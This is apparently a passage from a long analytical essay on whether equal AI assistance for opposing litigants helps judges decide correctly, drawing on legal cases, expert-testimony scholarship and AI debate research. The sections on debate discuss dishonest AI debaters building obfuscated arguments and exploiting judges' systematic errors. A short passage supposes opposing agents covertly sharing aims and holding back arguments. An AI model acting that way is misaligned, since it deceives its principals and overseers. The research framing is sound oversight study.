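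Opponents did better in the federal cases than in the state ones. A lawyer who has just lost has a strong reason to read the decision closely, and CorMedix's lawyer would have known that his client never said what the opinion quoted. These few cases can't show how often adversarial checking works, because they became known only after someone caught the error and so exclude any invented case that both sides and every judge missed.

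They also involve the kind of error for which the parity argument should be strongest. Anyone with a legal database can look up a citation, and an AI connected to one could check every citation in a brief in minutes. Two copies of the same model would both find that the case was missing, however similar their blind spots, because the answer comes from the database. People missed these errors mainly because they did not look. In *Payne*, some of the cases were real but did not support the points they were cited for. Detecting that takes more judgement, and two similar models could both get it wrong.

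Courts have begun to penalise lawyers who fail to check their opponents' citations. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes a California appeal in which the court fined one side's lawyer $10,000 for invented citations, but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not reported them. A Minnesota court said lawyers must do a basic check of their opponents' citations. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, called it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to punish lawyers whose own filings are accurate. That objection is somewhat weaker if AI makes such checks almost effortless.

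### Shared aims

Similar models might also share aims, which would be more serious than sharing errors. The adversarial process works because the claimant and the insurer want different things. If their AI agents had both acquired the same unintended preference in training, such as for avoiding conflict, each might hold back arguments that would help its own side. The judge would still see the agents disagree and could not tell that neither was making its full case. Checking for factual mistakes would not reveal this, because everything the agents said might be true.

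There is very little evidence on whether opposing agents would behave this way. Goel and colleagues mention in a single sentence that similarity between AI agents could help them cooperate but could also lead to scheming, where they covertly pursue aims their users did not choose, but they did not test this. In the prediction markets, the agents told to bet against the truth did oppose the others, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiment gave them no shared interest in cooperating.

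## How a non-expert can choose between two equally skilled experts

Suppose instead that the two AI systems disagree about the scan, and one of them is right. The insurer's report dates the fracture to years before the accident, and the claimant's report to the week of the accident. According to the fourth premise of the parity argument, the judge can tell which report is correct. Courts had this problem long before AI, whenever two able experts contradicted each other in front of people who lacked their training.

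*Trials & tribulations* quotes the US Supreme Court's 1858 observation that opposite opinions from supposed experts "may be obtained in any amount". Critics usually complained that experts would say anything for money, but choosing between experts is hard even when both are honest. Jurors need experts because they lack specialised knowledge, and for the same reason they cannot easily tell which expert is more accurate or more candid. A judge who has to screen out unsound testimony may be no better able to tell. Saks (2023) calls this problem the "expert dilemma" and credits its most famous statement to the American jurist Learned Hand, writing in 1901. Saks considers relying on a witness's credibility instead "more of an illusion than a solution".

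*Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (Brewer, 1998) argues that judges and jurors usually can't choose between scientific experts for good reasons. Brewer imagined mathematicians disagreeing about whether Andrew Wiles had really proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and twelve non-mathematicians settling the question after listening to both sides. He thought courts come disturbingly close to this. A well-founded choice requires an understanding of the aims and methods of science, which judges and jurors mostly lack, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. Brewer calls such a choice "epistemically arbitrary" because these cues don't give them an adequate reason to believe the expert they chose. He concludes that a verdict based on that choice often lacks legal justification too, since legal systems are committed to reaching decisions by non-arbitrary reasoning.

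Part of the problem may be that many judges ignore the science when they decide whether to admit scientific evidence, as Beecher-Monas (2000) argues in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*. But even a judge who tries hard will face disputes that exceed her training. For those disputes, Brewer's argument depends on whether the clues available to an outsider are any evidence of who is right.

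### Five clues, and what AI does to them

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) was less pessimistic than Brewer. He asked whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. He examined five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' assessments of the two (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

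An expert's arguments contain both esoteric statements, which a novice cannot assess for truth, and exoteric ones, which he can. For most judges, the statement that new bone on a scan shows several years of healing is esoteric. The statement that the claimant visited a clinic about the same arm four years ago is exoteric, because the judge can read the clinic's records. Esoteric statements usually make up much of the argument, but Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign of knowledge, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

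If both sides used equally capable AI systems, the judge could learn little from how quickly each side replied or whether it left points unanswered. Both would answer every point within seconds. A language model can also produce something that looks like a rebuttal to a true statement, so an unanswered point might only show that one side ran out of computing time.

Agreement from other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which says how far new evidence should change a belief. If expert X has already said that the fracture is fresh, then Y's agreement multiplies the odds that it is fresh by:

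P(Y agrees with X | fresh) / P(Y agrees with X | old)

If Y would agree with X just as often when X was wrong as when X was right, Y's agreement adds nothing. Suppose the judge starts out thinking a fracture is equally likely to be fresh or old, and each AI model dates 80 percent of scans correctly. One model's report that the fracture is fresh raises the probability to 80 percent. If a second model agrees, the probability rises to 94 percent if the two models' errors are independent, but stays at 80 percent if the second model is an exact copy of the first. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, as different models' errors did on the forecasting questions, the probability rises to 87 percent. A party could also run ten models and show the judge only the four that agreed with it.

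Third parties' assessments and evidence of bias help a novice when they favour one expert over the other. Benchmark scores are the nearest thing an AI model has to credentials, but two comparable models have similar scores, so these do little to help a judge choose between them. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice with one report of each type would have reason to prefer the non-profit one. But each party's AI works for that party, so the judge should discount both. The judge might learn more from the instructions each side gave its AI, if the protection for lawyers' work did not keep them private.

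Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some expertise, even if nobody else understands the method. Jurors seldom benefit from this, because they cannot look up how often each witness has been right.

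A court could test an AI model more thoroughly than a human expert, by running it on thousands of old scans for which the date of the injury is known. No human expert would agree to such a long test. But if both sides use the same model, its record cannot show which of the two reports is right. The test would also have to use the model as an advocate, because a model that dates 95 percent of fractures correctly when asked a neutral question may do much worse when told to show that a fracture is old.

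### When better advocates make worse decisions

A small model shows what is at stake when these clues weaken. Suppose that the side that is right looks convincing to the judge with probability a, and the side that is wrong with probability b, independently of each other. If only one side looks convincing, the judge picks it. If both do, or neither does, the judge tosses a coin. The probability of a correct decision is:

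a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

So accuracy depends only on the difference between a and b. Here is what happens when better AI changes them:

| | a | b | Only one side convincing | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advocates | 0.80 | 0.40 | 56% | 70% |
| Both more persuasive | 0.98 | 0.90 | 12% | 54% |
| Better proof and better rebuttal | 0.98 | 0.20 | 79% | 89% |

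In the second row, both sides have improved and the court does little better than chance. When only one side is convincing, the judge is still right about 85 percent of the time, but only one side is convincing in about one case in eight, down from more than half. In the third row, the parties are again equally skilled, but their skill has helped the truthful side more.

In a real civil case the claimant has to prove her claim, so a tie goes to the insurer rather than being decided by a coin toss. If half of all claims are valid, this rule leaves the overall accuracy in the table unchanged, but it moves most of the errors onto claimants. Equal AI assistance can therefore favour the side that benefits when the judge is confused. With ordinary advocates, a claimant with a valid claim wins 48 percent of the time. If AI makes both sides more persuasive, she wins 10 percent of the time, because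 the insurer's AI can nearly always make the case look evenly balanced. If AI instead improves proof and rebuttal, she wins 78 percent of the time.

### When rivalry brings out the truth

Whether b rises or falls depends largely on what the parties can prove. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when people with a stake in a decision will give the decision-maker all the relevant information. They assumed the information was verifiable, so a party could withhold a scan, for example, but could not present a false one as real.

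If the decision-maker is well informed and thinks strategically, one party may be enough to bring out the facts. A judge who knows that the claimant has a scan, and that she would gain by showing a fresh fracture, can treat her silence as a sign that the fracture is old. A less sophisticated judge would not draw that inference, but a rival party can supply the missing evidence. If the insurer produces the record of an old back complaint, the judge doesn't need to have suspected that one existed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, at least one party must want the facts known, whatever they are.

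This is the best theoretical support for the parity argument, since it lets an ordinary judge reach the right decision without matching the parties' expertise. But Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It makes up for those weaknesses only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. A fact that both sides would rather hide may stay hidden. The party that wants a fact known must also have proof of it, and the claimant has no proof of what the insurer paid other people.

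Disclosure may also cost money. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when proving something is costly, a party may reveal less because others are revealing more, so adding an informed party can leave the decision-maker worse off. Cheap AI should help, because finding and presenting the relevant page of a medical file would cost very little.

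#### What changes when parties can mislead

Much of what experts say is harder to verify than a document. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two parties who both know the truth, want opposite decisions and can misreport it. Lying has a drawback that grows with the size of the lie, which might be the work of making it plausible or the risk to the party's reputation. The decision-maker would learn nothing from such opponents if lying had no drawback, and everything if lying were impossible. Between these extremes, some equilibria reveal the whole truth, but only if the decision-maker holds implausible beliefs, such as that a party who departs from its expected report has deliberately harmed its own case. Once Vaccari rules out those beliefs, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the decision-maker is sometimes misled even though both parties know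 the truth.

The two sides still have an incentive to mislead when they are evenly matched. In that version of the model, the decision-maker follows whichever report is more extreme. If each further step from the truth is more burdensome than the last, the parties are also more likely to tell large lies than small ones.

A party won't tell a lie that costs more than the party could gain from it. Suppose winning is worth $100,000 to the insurer, and each year by which it misdates the fracture costs it $20,000 in extra work and risk. It will never misdate the fracture by more than five years. If AI cuts that cost to $5,000 per year of misdating, the limit becomes 20 years. But the claimant's AI could raise the cost by making her more likely to expose the lie. Courts move towards the second row of the table if the reduction in cost is larger, and towards the third if the increase is larger.

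The kind of decision also matters. Vaccari contrasts his result with a model by Emons and Fluet in which the decision-maker can choose any number rather than one of two options. In that model, the parties exaggerate in opposite directions and the decision-maker can work back to the truth. By analogy, a judge may find it easier to set the claimant's damages than to decide whether the accident caused her injury. But the judge still has to know roughly how much each side exaggerates, and experience with human experts may be a poor guide when AI is involved.

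Evidence that nobody can verify may still be useful if it is easier for an honest party to produce. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* builds a model of legal penalties on this idea, in which how hard it is to produce evidence depends on how a person has behaved. A company that inspected its brakes every month already has the inspection notes, while one that didn't would have to invent them. If AI can invent a year of convincing notes in a minute, producing false notes becomes nearly as easy as producing real ones, and there is little reason to give the notes any weight.

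### What mock jurors do with two experts

Psychologists have used mock trials to test whether an opposing expert improves decisions. The expert might make jurors more sensitive to quality, so that they trust weak evidence less and strong evidence as much as before, or might make them more sceptical of all evidence. In the accuracy formula, greater sensitivity lowers only b, while scepticism lowers both a and b. If a and b each fall by 0.2, to 0.6 and 0.2, accuracy stays at 70 percent.

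In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court treated opposing experts as a safeguard against junk science. Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* reports three studies of why the safeguard had not worked in earlier research. In one experiment, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the quality of the defence expert's methods varied. Some jurors read no reply, some read an ordinary reply from a prosecution expert, and the rest read a reply that addressed the first expert's methods. Jurors who read either reply gave more guilty verdicts than those who read none, whether the defence expert's methods were good or bad. The replies had made them sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at spotting flaws.

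Experts who testify about eyewitnesses tend to have a similar effect. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports a review of 12 studies from before 1995. Expert testimony made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses in 10 of them, but it increased sensitivity in only two of the eight that could test for it. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors' Perceptions* reports mixed results from research on disputed confessions. Several studies found no effect on verdicts. In another, jurors who heard an expert on false confessions convicted less often whether or not the police had lied to the suspect about the evidence.

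A mock sexual assault trial produced a more encouraging result. All 155 participants heard invalid testimony about hair comparison. A defence expert who explained its limits increased not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge made no difference. But the expert may have made participants more sceptical in general, rather than better at distinguishing valid from invalid testimony. Testing which explanation is right would require a study that also includes valid hair comparison testimony.

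Jurors who recognise stronger evidence may also fail to act on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants rated research-based testimony as more credible than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference. Credentials can also mislead. *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* found that participants favoured an insanity verdict more often after reading a less qualified expert than after reading one with a doctorate and years of experience. One suggested explanation is that they saw the better-qualified expert as a hired gun.

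#### Cross-examination about the research

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, gave mock jurors two opposing experts, one with strong research and one with weak research. All the jurors heard a cross-examination about matters such as credentials. Half also heard questions that exposed flaws in the weaker expert's research, and when deciding individually, these jurors sided with the stronger expert more often. The extra questions had made them more sensitive to the difference in quality, a sensitivity that an adversarial process needs.

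Groups of jurors were more likely to reach the verdict that matched the stronger research when the members who already favoured that verdict talked more about the experts themselves, including their credentials, and less about the research. Comments about the experts apparently persuaded jurors who had not found the research convincing.

The benefit from cross-examination supports the parity argument to a point. With a good AI, a claimant could ask detailed questions about an expert's methods that she couldn't have written herself. But Salerno and colleagues aimed such questions only at the weaker expert. If both sides had AI, the insurer would put equally detailed questions to the stronger one, and jurors would have to work out which criticisms were sound. Lawyers already attack expert testimony without much regard to its quality. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective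 means to educate jurors* describes research in which 95 percent of attorneys said they would ask the judge to exclude the other side's expert testimony, whether or not it was valid. Such a request therefore gives the judge almost no information about the testimony's validity.

Mock jurors are an imperfect guide to judges, who have more time and can ask questions. These studies also used human witnesses, whereas experiments with AI debaters test more directly how people judge two capable AI systems.

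### Checking a case one could not have built

Defenders of adversarial process can reply that a judge can find out that a report is wrong without understanding all of it. For example, she can check whether the documents it quotes contain the quoted words. If an insurer's analysis of a scan says that the claimant broke the same arm in a fall four years ago, and the hospital's record of that fall describes the other arm, the judge can reject that part of the argument without knowing any radiology.

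An opponent makes such checks much more efficient. Suppose a report contains 100 factual claims, five of them false, and the judge has time to check ten. If she picks them at random, she has a 42 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. If the claimant's AI has checked everything and lists the five, she can confirm them all in half the time. Even a longer list that included some bad objections would help if she could test each one quickly.

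A non-expert can also check an expert's past statements. If the insurer's AI treated the same healing pattern as recent in one case and old in another, depending on which helped the insurer, a judge can see the contradiction without knowing which reading is correct. She can also question the AI for far longer than any human witness would tolerate, or change an irrelevant detail and see whether its answer changes. Saks mentions another legal tool, the oath, which has no obvious effect on a language model. The lawyer who files the model's report can still be fined for what it contains.

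These checks work best when a conclusion rests on a false statement that the judge can test. They help much less when every quotation and date is accurate and the experts disagree only about, say, how fast bone heals in someone of the claimant's age. A capable AI can help the side that is wrong by steering the argument toward such questions, because any mistake the judge could confirm would damage that side's case. Once the dispute has narrowed to such a question, the judge must learn enough to answer it, get help from someone independent, such as a court-appointed expert, or decide the case on the burden of proof.

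## Human judges of debates between equally capable AIs

AI safety researchers have tested the fourth premise more directly, using a set-up they call debate. Two AI systems, often copies of the same model, argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either, and the researchers count how often the judge picks the right answer. They hope to use debate to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided, but the judge has the same problem as a court that hears two able experts disagree about a scan.

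### How a debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AI agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The AIs narrow the dispute as they argue, so the judge does not have to understand the whole subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a piece of software. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes a single step, which uses a library of ready-made code, and says the library does not behave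 as the first AI claims. The first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the version in use differs from the documented one, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

Debate can save the judge a great deal of work. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument goes six levels deep, it contains a million basic claims. A judge who follows one line of attack sees six lists of ten claims and checks one basic claim at the end.

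Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. Without debate, a judge with limited time can settle only questions whose answer comes with a proof short enough to check (the class NP). If both debaters argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. One such question is who wins a board game of limited length if neither player makes a mistake. A written proof might have to cover every possible reply, but if each debater plays one side, the judge only has to watch one game.

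This works only if the debaters are equally capable and play perfectly, and the judge gets the last small step right. Irving and colleagues also hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. A false claim usually needs other false claims to support it, and an opponent who keeps pressing should eventually reach one the judge can recognise as false.

In their first experiment, the judge was a computer program that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels while two agents tried to convince it of different answers. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. However, pixels are verifiable evidence of the kind Milgrom and Roberts assumed, and much of what an expert says cannot be verified.

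The original theory requires perfect play, for which the honest debater might have to simulate another AI for an exponential number of steps, possibly more than any real computer could finish. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially more. In principle, a claimant with the truth on her side could then win with far less computing power than the insurer. But the debaters would have to write out a complete argument that answered every plausible objection in advance, so they would lose most of the saving from narrowing the dispute.

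### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described tests of the method with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions with counterintuitive answers. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution to it.

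Suppose the insurer's AI argues that the claimant's fracture is old, using a chain of 200 small inferences about bone growth. One inference is false, but neither side's AI can tell which. Even if the claimant's AI is sure the conclusion is wrong, it has to guess which inference to challenge, with a 1 in 200 chance of being right. The objection will probably fail, leaving the judge with little to distinguish this argument from a sound one of the same length. Equal ability does not help the claimant here, because even the AI that built the argument cannot find its flaw.

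Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper offers a partial solution. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

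The claimant's AI therefore no longer has to find the false inference among the 200. It can give each a 99.5 percent chance of being true, which is reasonable if one in 200 is false. If the inferences were independent, the conclusion would then be only 37 percent likely. To win, the insurer's AI would have to show that a particular estimate was wrong, and it does not know where the flaw is either.

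However, the estimator could use the same tactic against a sound argument. The difference between 99.5 and 99.95 percent per inference is hard to judge, but it raises the probability of the conclusion from 37 to 90 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. For example, an argument that a fracture is fresh is stable if it rests on five independent signs, any three of which would be enough. If the judge's confidence in each sign falls from 90 to 85 percent, the probability of the conclusion only falls from 99 to 97 percent.

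An honest prover loses if it has only unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety when training an AI. In court, this rule would work like a heavy burden of proof. A claimant who had to act as the prover could lose a valid claim because the only available argument for it was long and delicate.

The guarantee also applies on average over many debates, after the estimator has trained against a prover whose strategy stays fixed. But a claimant has one case, and the insurer can change its strategy before her trial. The July 2026 version corrects an error in how the main theorem defined stability.

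### Judges who make predictable mistakes

These theories assume that the human answers the last narrow question correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human mistakes, in a theory where a person questions a single AI. Each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one. For example, someone who checks 200 entries in a sound conference schedule, with a 1 percent chance of wrongly seeing a conflict in each, will reject the schedule 87 percent of the time. If an opponent had to name the one entry it objects to, the person would check only that entry, and the risk would fall to 1 percent. This is an advantage of debate, provided the opponent can find the flaw in a false claim.

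A judge's predictable mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Suppose a judge answers 95 percent of narrow questions correctly. If her errors are random, a well-run debate should end correctly about 95 percent of the time. But if all her errors concern how fast bone heals in older people, the insurer's AI can try to steer every debate toward that subject. A repeat player would have many chances to learn what a particular judge gets wrong.

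Carro and colleagues cite work in which training against a weaker AI judge made debaters' answers to mathematical problems more accurate but also taught them to exploit the judge.

### Debates about a hidden text

The first successful experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about short stories and could quote from the text, which the judge could not read. Debate made judges more accurate than consultancy, in which one expert argues unopposed for an assigned answer. Earlier experiments with the same set of questions had found no significant gain from debates of one or two turns.

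*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives the likely reasons for the difference. In the successful experiment, the judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. They also had no access to the story, whereas judges in the earlier work could read it for a short time.

Khan and colleagues (2024) then used AI debaters who could read a text hidden from the judges, and both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that in consultancy, where the AI has no opponent, judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and became less accurate. Together these results are good evidence for the parity argument, because they show that greater persuasive skill improved judges' accuracy when the AI had an opponent and reduced it otherwise.

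The benefit mostly disappeared when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on tasks of this kind, including mathematics and coding, and found that debate offered little advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Debate could even reduce accuracy if the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping her check an argument.

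Courts hear both kinds of dispute. A judge with 40,000 pages in front of her is in much the same position as someone who has not read the story, and two AI systems that quote the relevant pages could help her a good deal. The discouraging results are more relevant when everyone has seen the evidence, such as a scan, and the dispute is about what it means.

### Claude against Claude before 507 judgments

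Carro and colleagues ran the closest test so far of ordinary people judging two equally capable modern AI systems. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and they argued about ten subjects in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and 3D printing of human organs. For each subject, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. The debaters spoke at the same time, for three turns of up to 100 words each.

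In one debate, an AI defended the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. A second AI defended the false statement that the government had funded exploratory research and then given up. The first cited Concorde and the date of the ban. The second replied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, so there had been nothing to ban.

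The researchers recruited English speakers online and told them not to look anything up. Each person first said what they believed about the subject in general, then chose one of the two specific statements. After reading one debate, they chose again. In the consultancy condition, the person questioned one copy of Claude that defended an assigned answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The researchers kept 507 of roughly 690 responses, removing some at random so that about half the judges began with a false general belief.

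| What people did | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI (consultancy) | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then judged a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate before talking to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before talking to two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

(The last two sample sizes are the ones that the paper's percentages imply. The five add up to 493, so they do not fully account for the reported 507.)

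In the main debate condition, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way, a statistically significant improvement. In consultancy, where people questioned a single AI, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

But the judges were still wrong in about two cases in five. By the accuracy formula for two experts, this means the correct side looked convincing only about 15 percentage points more often than the wrong one. With 92 judges, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 67 percent, a range that includes chance. The group that read a debate scored about 9 points higher than the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the human results do not establish that debate beats consultancy.

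The people who went on to a discussion also read a debate first and judged the same claim before and after it. Adding them gives 324 judges. About 59 percent were right after the debate, which is clearly better than chance. The main debate group happened to start with an unusually low score, so including the others lowers the average gain from 16 points to 10, which is probably the better estimate.

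Accuracy depended heavily on what judges believed beforehand. In the main condition, it rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among judges who started with a true general belief, and from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among those who started with a false one. Debate corrected many of these judges, but a claimant whose judge began with the wrong idea about fractures would still have had less than an even chance.

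Rahman and colleagues (2025) had also found that debate helped people assess factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues report that the human judges in that earlier study improved less, although they had started with higher accuracy.

#### Confidence and panels

Judges were right more often when they were highly confident. In the data Carro and colleagues used to test this, 61 percent of all judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 75 percent of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Judges were that confident in only 28 percent of their judgments. An AI developer could discard judgments made with less confidence when training a model, but a court has to decide every case.

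Voting by groups produced the highest accuracy. The researchers formed 72 groups of three afterwards, each made up of people who had read the same debate. A simple majority was right in 62.5 percent of groups, and weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3 percent, a difference of two groups. Three independent judges who are each right 59 percent of the time would reach a correct majority 63 percent of the time, so the improvement is about what one would expect from counting votes.

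Larger panels would help only if their members did not share a mistake. With weighted voting, groups in which most people began with a true general belief reached 86.1 percent accuracy, while groups in which most began with a false one reached 44.4 percent. If each member is more likely to be wrong than right, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy either. Some people discussed the question in small groups for up to ten minutes after the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Others talked with two AI models, one for each side, and improved from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. These discussions were much shorter than a jury's, but the results give no reason to assume that deliberation will correct mistaken judgments people form from a debate.

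### When nobody opposes the AI

An AI without an opponent can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 56 top competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could earn bonuses. In written conversations, they shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group. The AI shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, so its total effect was about one and a half times theirs.

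The experiment measured changes in opinion about policy, so it does not show that the AI led people away from the truth. It gives a rough idea of what a claimant without AI could face against an insurer with it. Even an excellent human advocate might not fully make up for the lack of AI, at least in a written exchange where an AI can produce facts quickly. Advocates in court also have the record, witnesses and procedural rules. The consultancy results are more worrying because a single advocate made people more confident but not more accurate.

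Consultancy is a weak comparison partly because the consultant is usually wrong about half the time. A judge might instead consult a neutral AI that gives its honest answer and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested something close to this with 192 people and a version of GPT-4 that answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. Showing people arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but did not improve it overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were false.

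Debate also looks worse than asking an AI directly in Carro and colleagues' data. Before reading any arguments, their AI judges chose the right statement about 80 percent of the time on average, well above people's accuracy after a debate. The models' training data probably included many of the facts. Even so, on questions like these, a person with good reason to trust a weaker AI would have done better to ask it a neutral question than to judge a debate between two stronger ones.

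### What AI judges gained from debate

Reading a debate did not reliably help those AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that could be chance, and a small open model from Google fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. This does not easily explain the good results for humans, who were presumably further behind the debaters than most of the AI judges were.

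Panels of AI judges did no better unless their members differed. When the researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs and made groups of three reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. In discussions without forced consensus, judges in the minority gave up their answer 25.8 percent of the time when they were right and 17.7 percent of the time when they were wrong. Discussion did help panels of seven judges that used several models, raising accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the improvement cannot be credited to the mixture of models alone.

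Elasky and colleagues give a more specific account of when an opponent helps. They wanted to know whether debate could label AI answers as right or wrong accurately enough to use in training. One AI answered a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged the answer. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised these scores by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, though for the coding pair this was with one judging prompt. It made no real difference in the other two pairings.

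The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges became much less likely to check the answer after hearing the critic. They treated its objection as testimony and summarised it. This danger is familiar in court, where a judge may record that the experts disagreed and inquire no further. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

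They also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, and that the judge got almost all the benefit from the critic's first objection. If that holds for legal disputes, a court could save much of the cost of AI-assisted litigation by allowing each side one reply. However, the result comes from problems with a definite answer and a critic that was free to agree, whereas an insurer's AI would object whether or not the claimant was right.

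Judging a debate gets harder as the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters widens. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four ways for a weaker AI to oversee a stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four methods did worse as the stronger system improved. Better AI for both parties could therefore leave a judge less able to decide between them, even though the parties remain equal.

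### Letting the experts settle it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with collaboration in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They used difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the exact point on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. Two much weaker models acted as judges.

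Judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after the cooperative exchange, 57.0 percent when each expert gave its own reasons without an exchange, and 49.2 percent after a debate. On their own, the judges had been right about 20 percent of the time.

The cooperative method worked largely by taking the decision away from the judge. The two models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted their answer almost every time. Someone who always trusted the more accurate model would have been right 64.6 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than judges using the cooperative method. The method also did worse than debate when the researchers used stronger judges.

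Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are trying to find the truth, which opposing parties in a lawsuit are not. If the insurer's AI conceded a point whenever it found the claimant's argument better, the insurer would replace it or change its instructions. A court could still order both parties to have their systems list the facts they agree on and the exact step in the argument where they disagree. The insurer would have to agree to its system's instructions before knowing which concessions would hurt its case.

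### From 600 words to a trial

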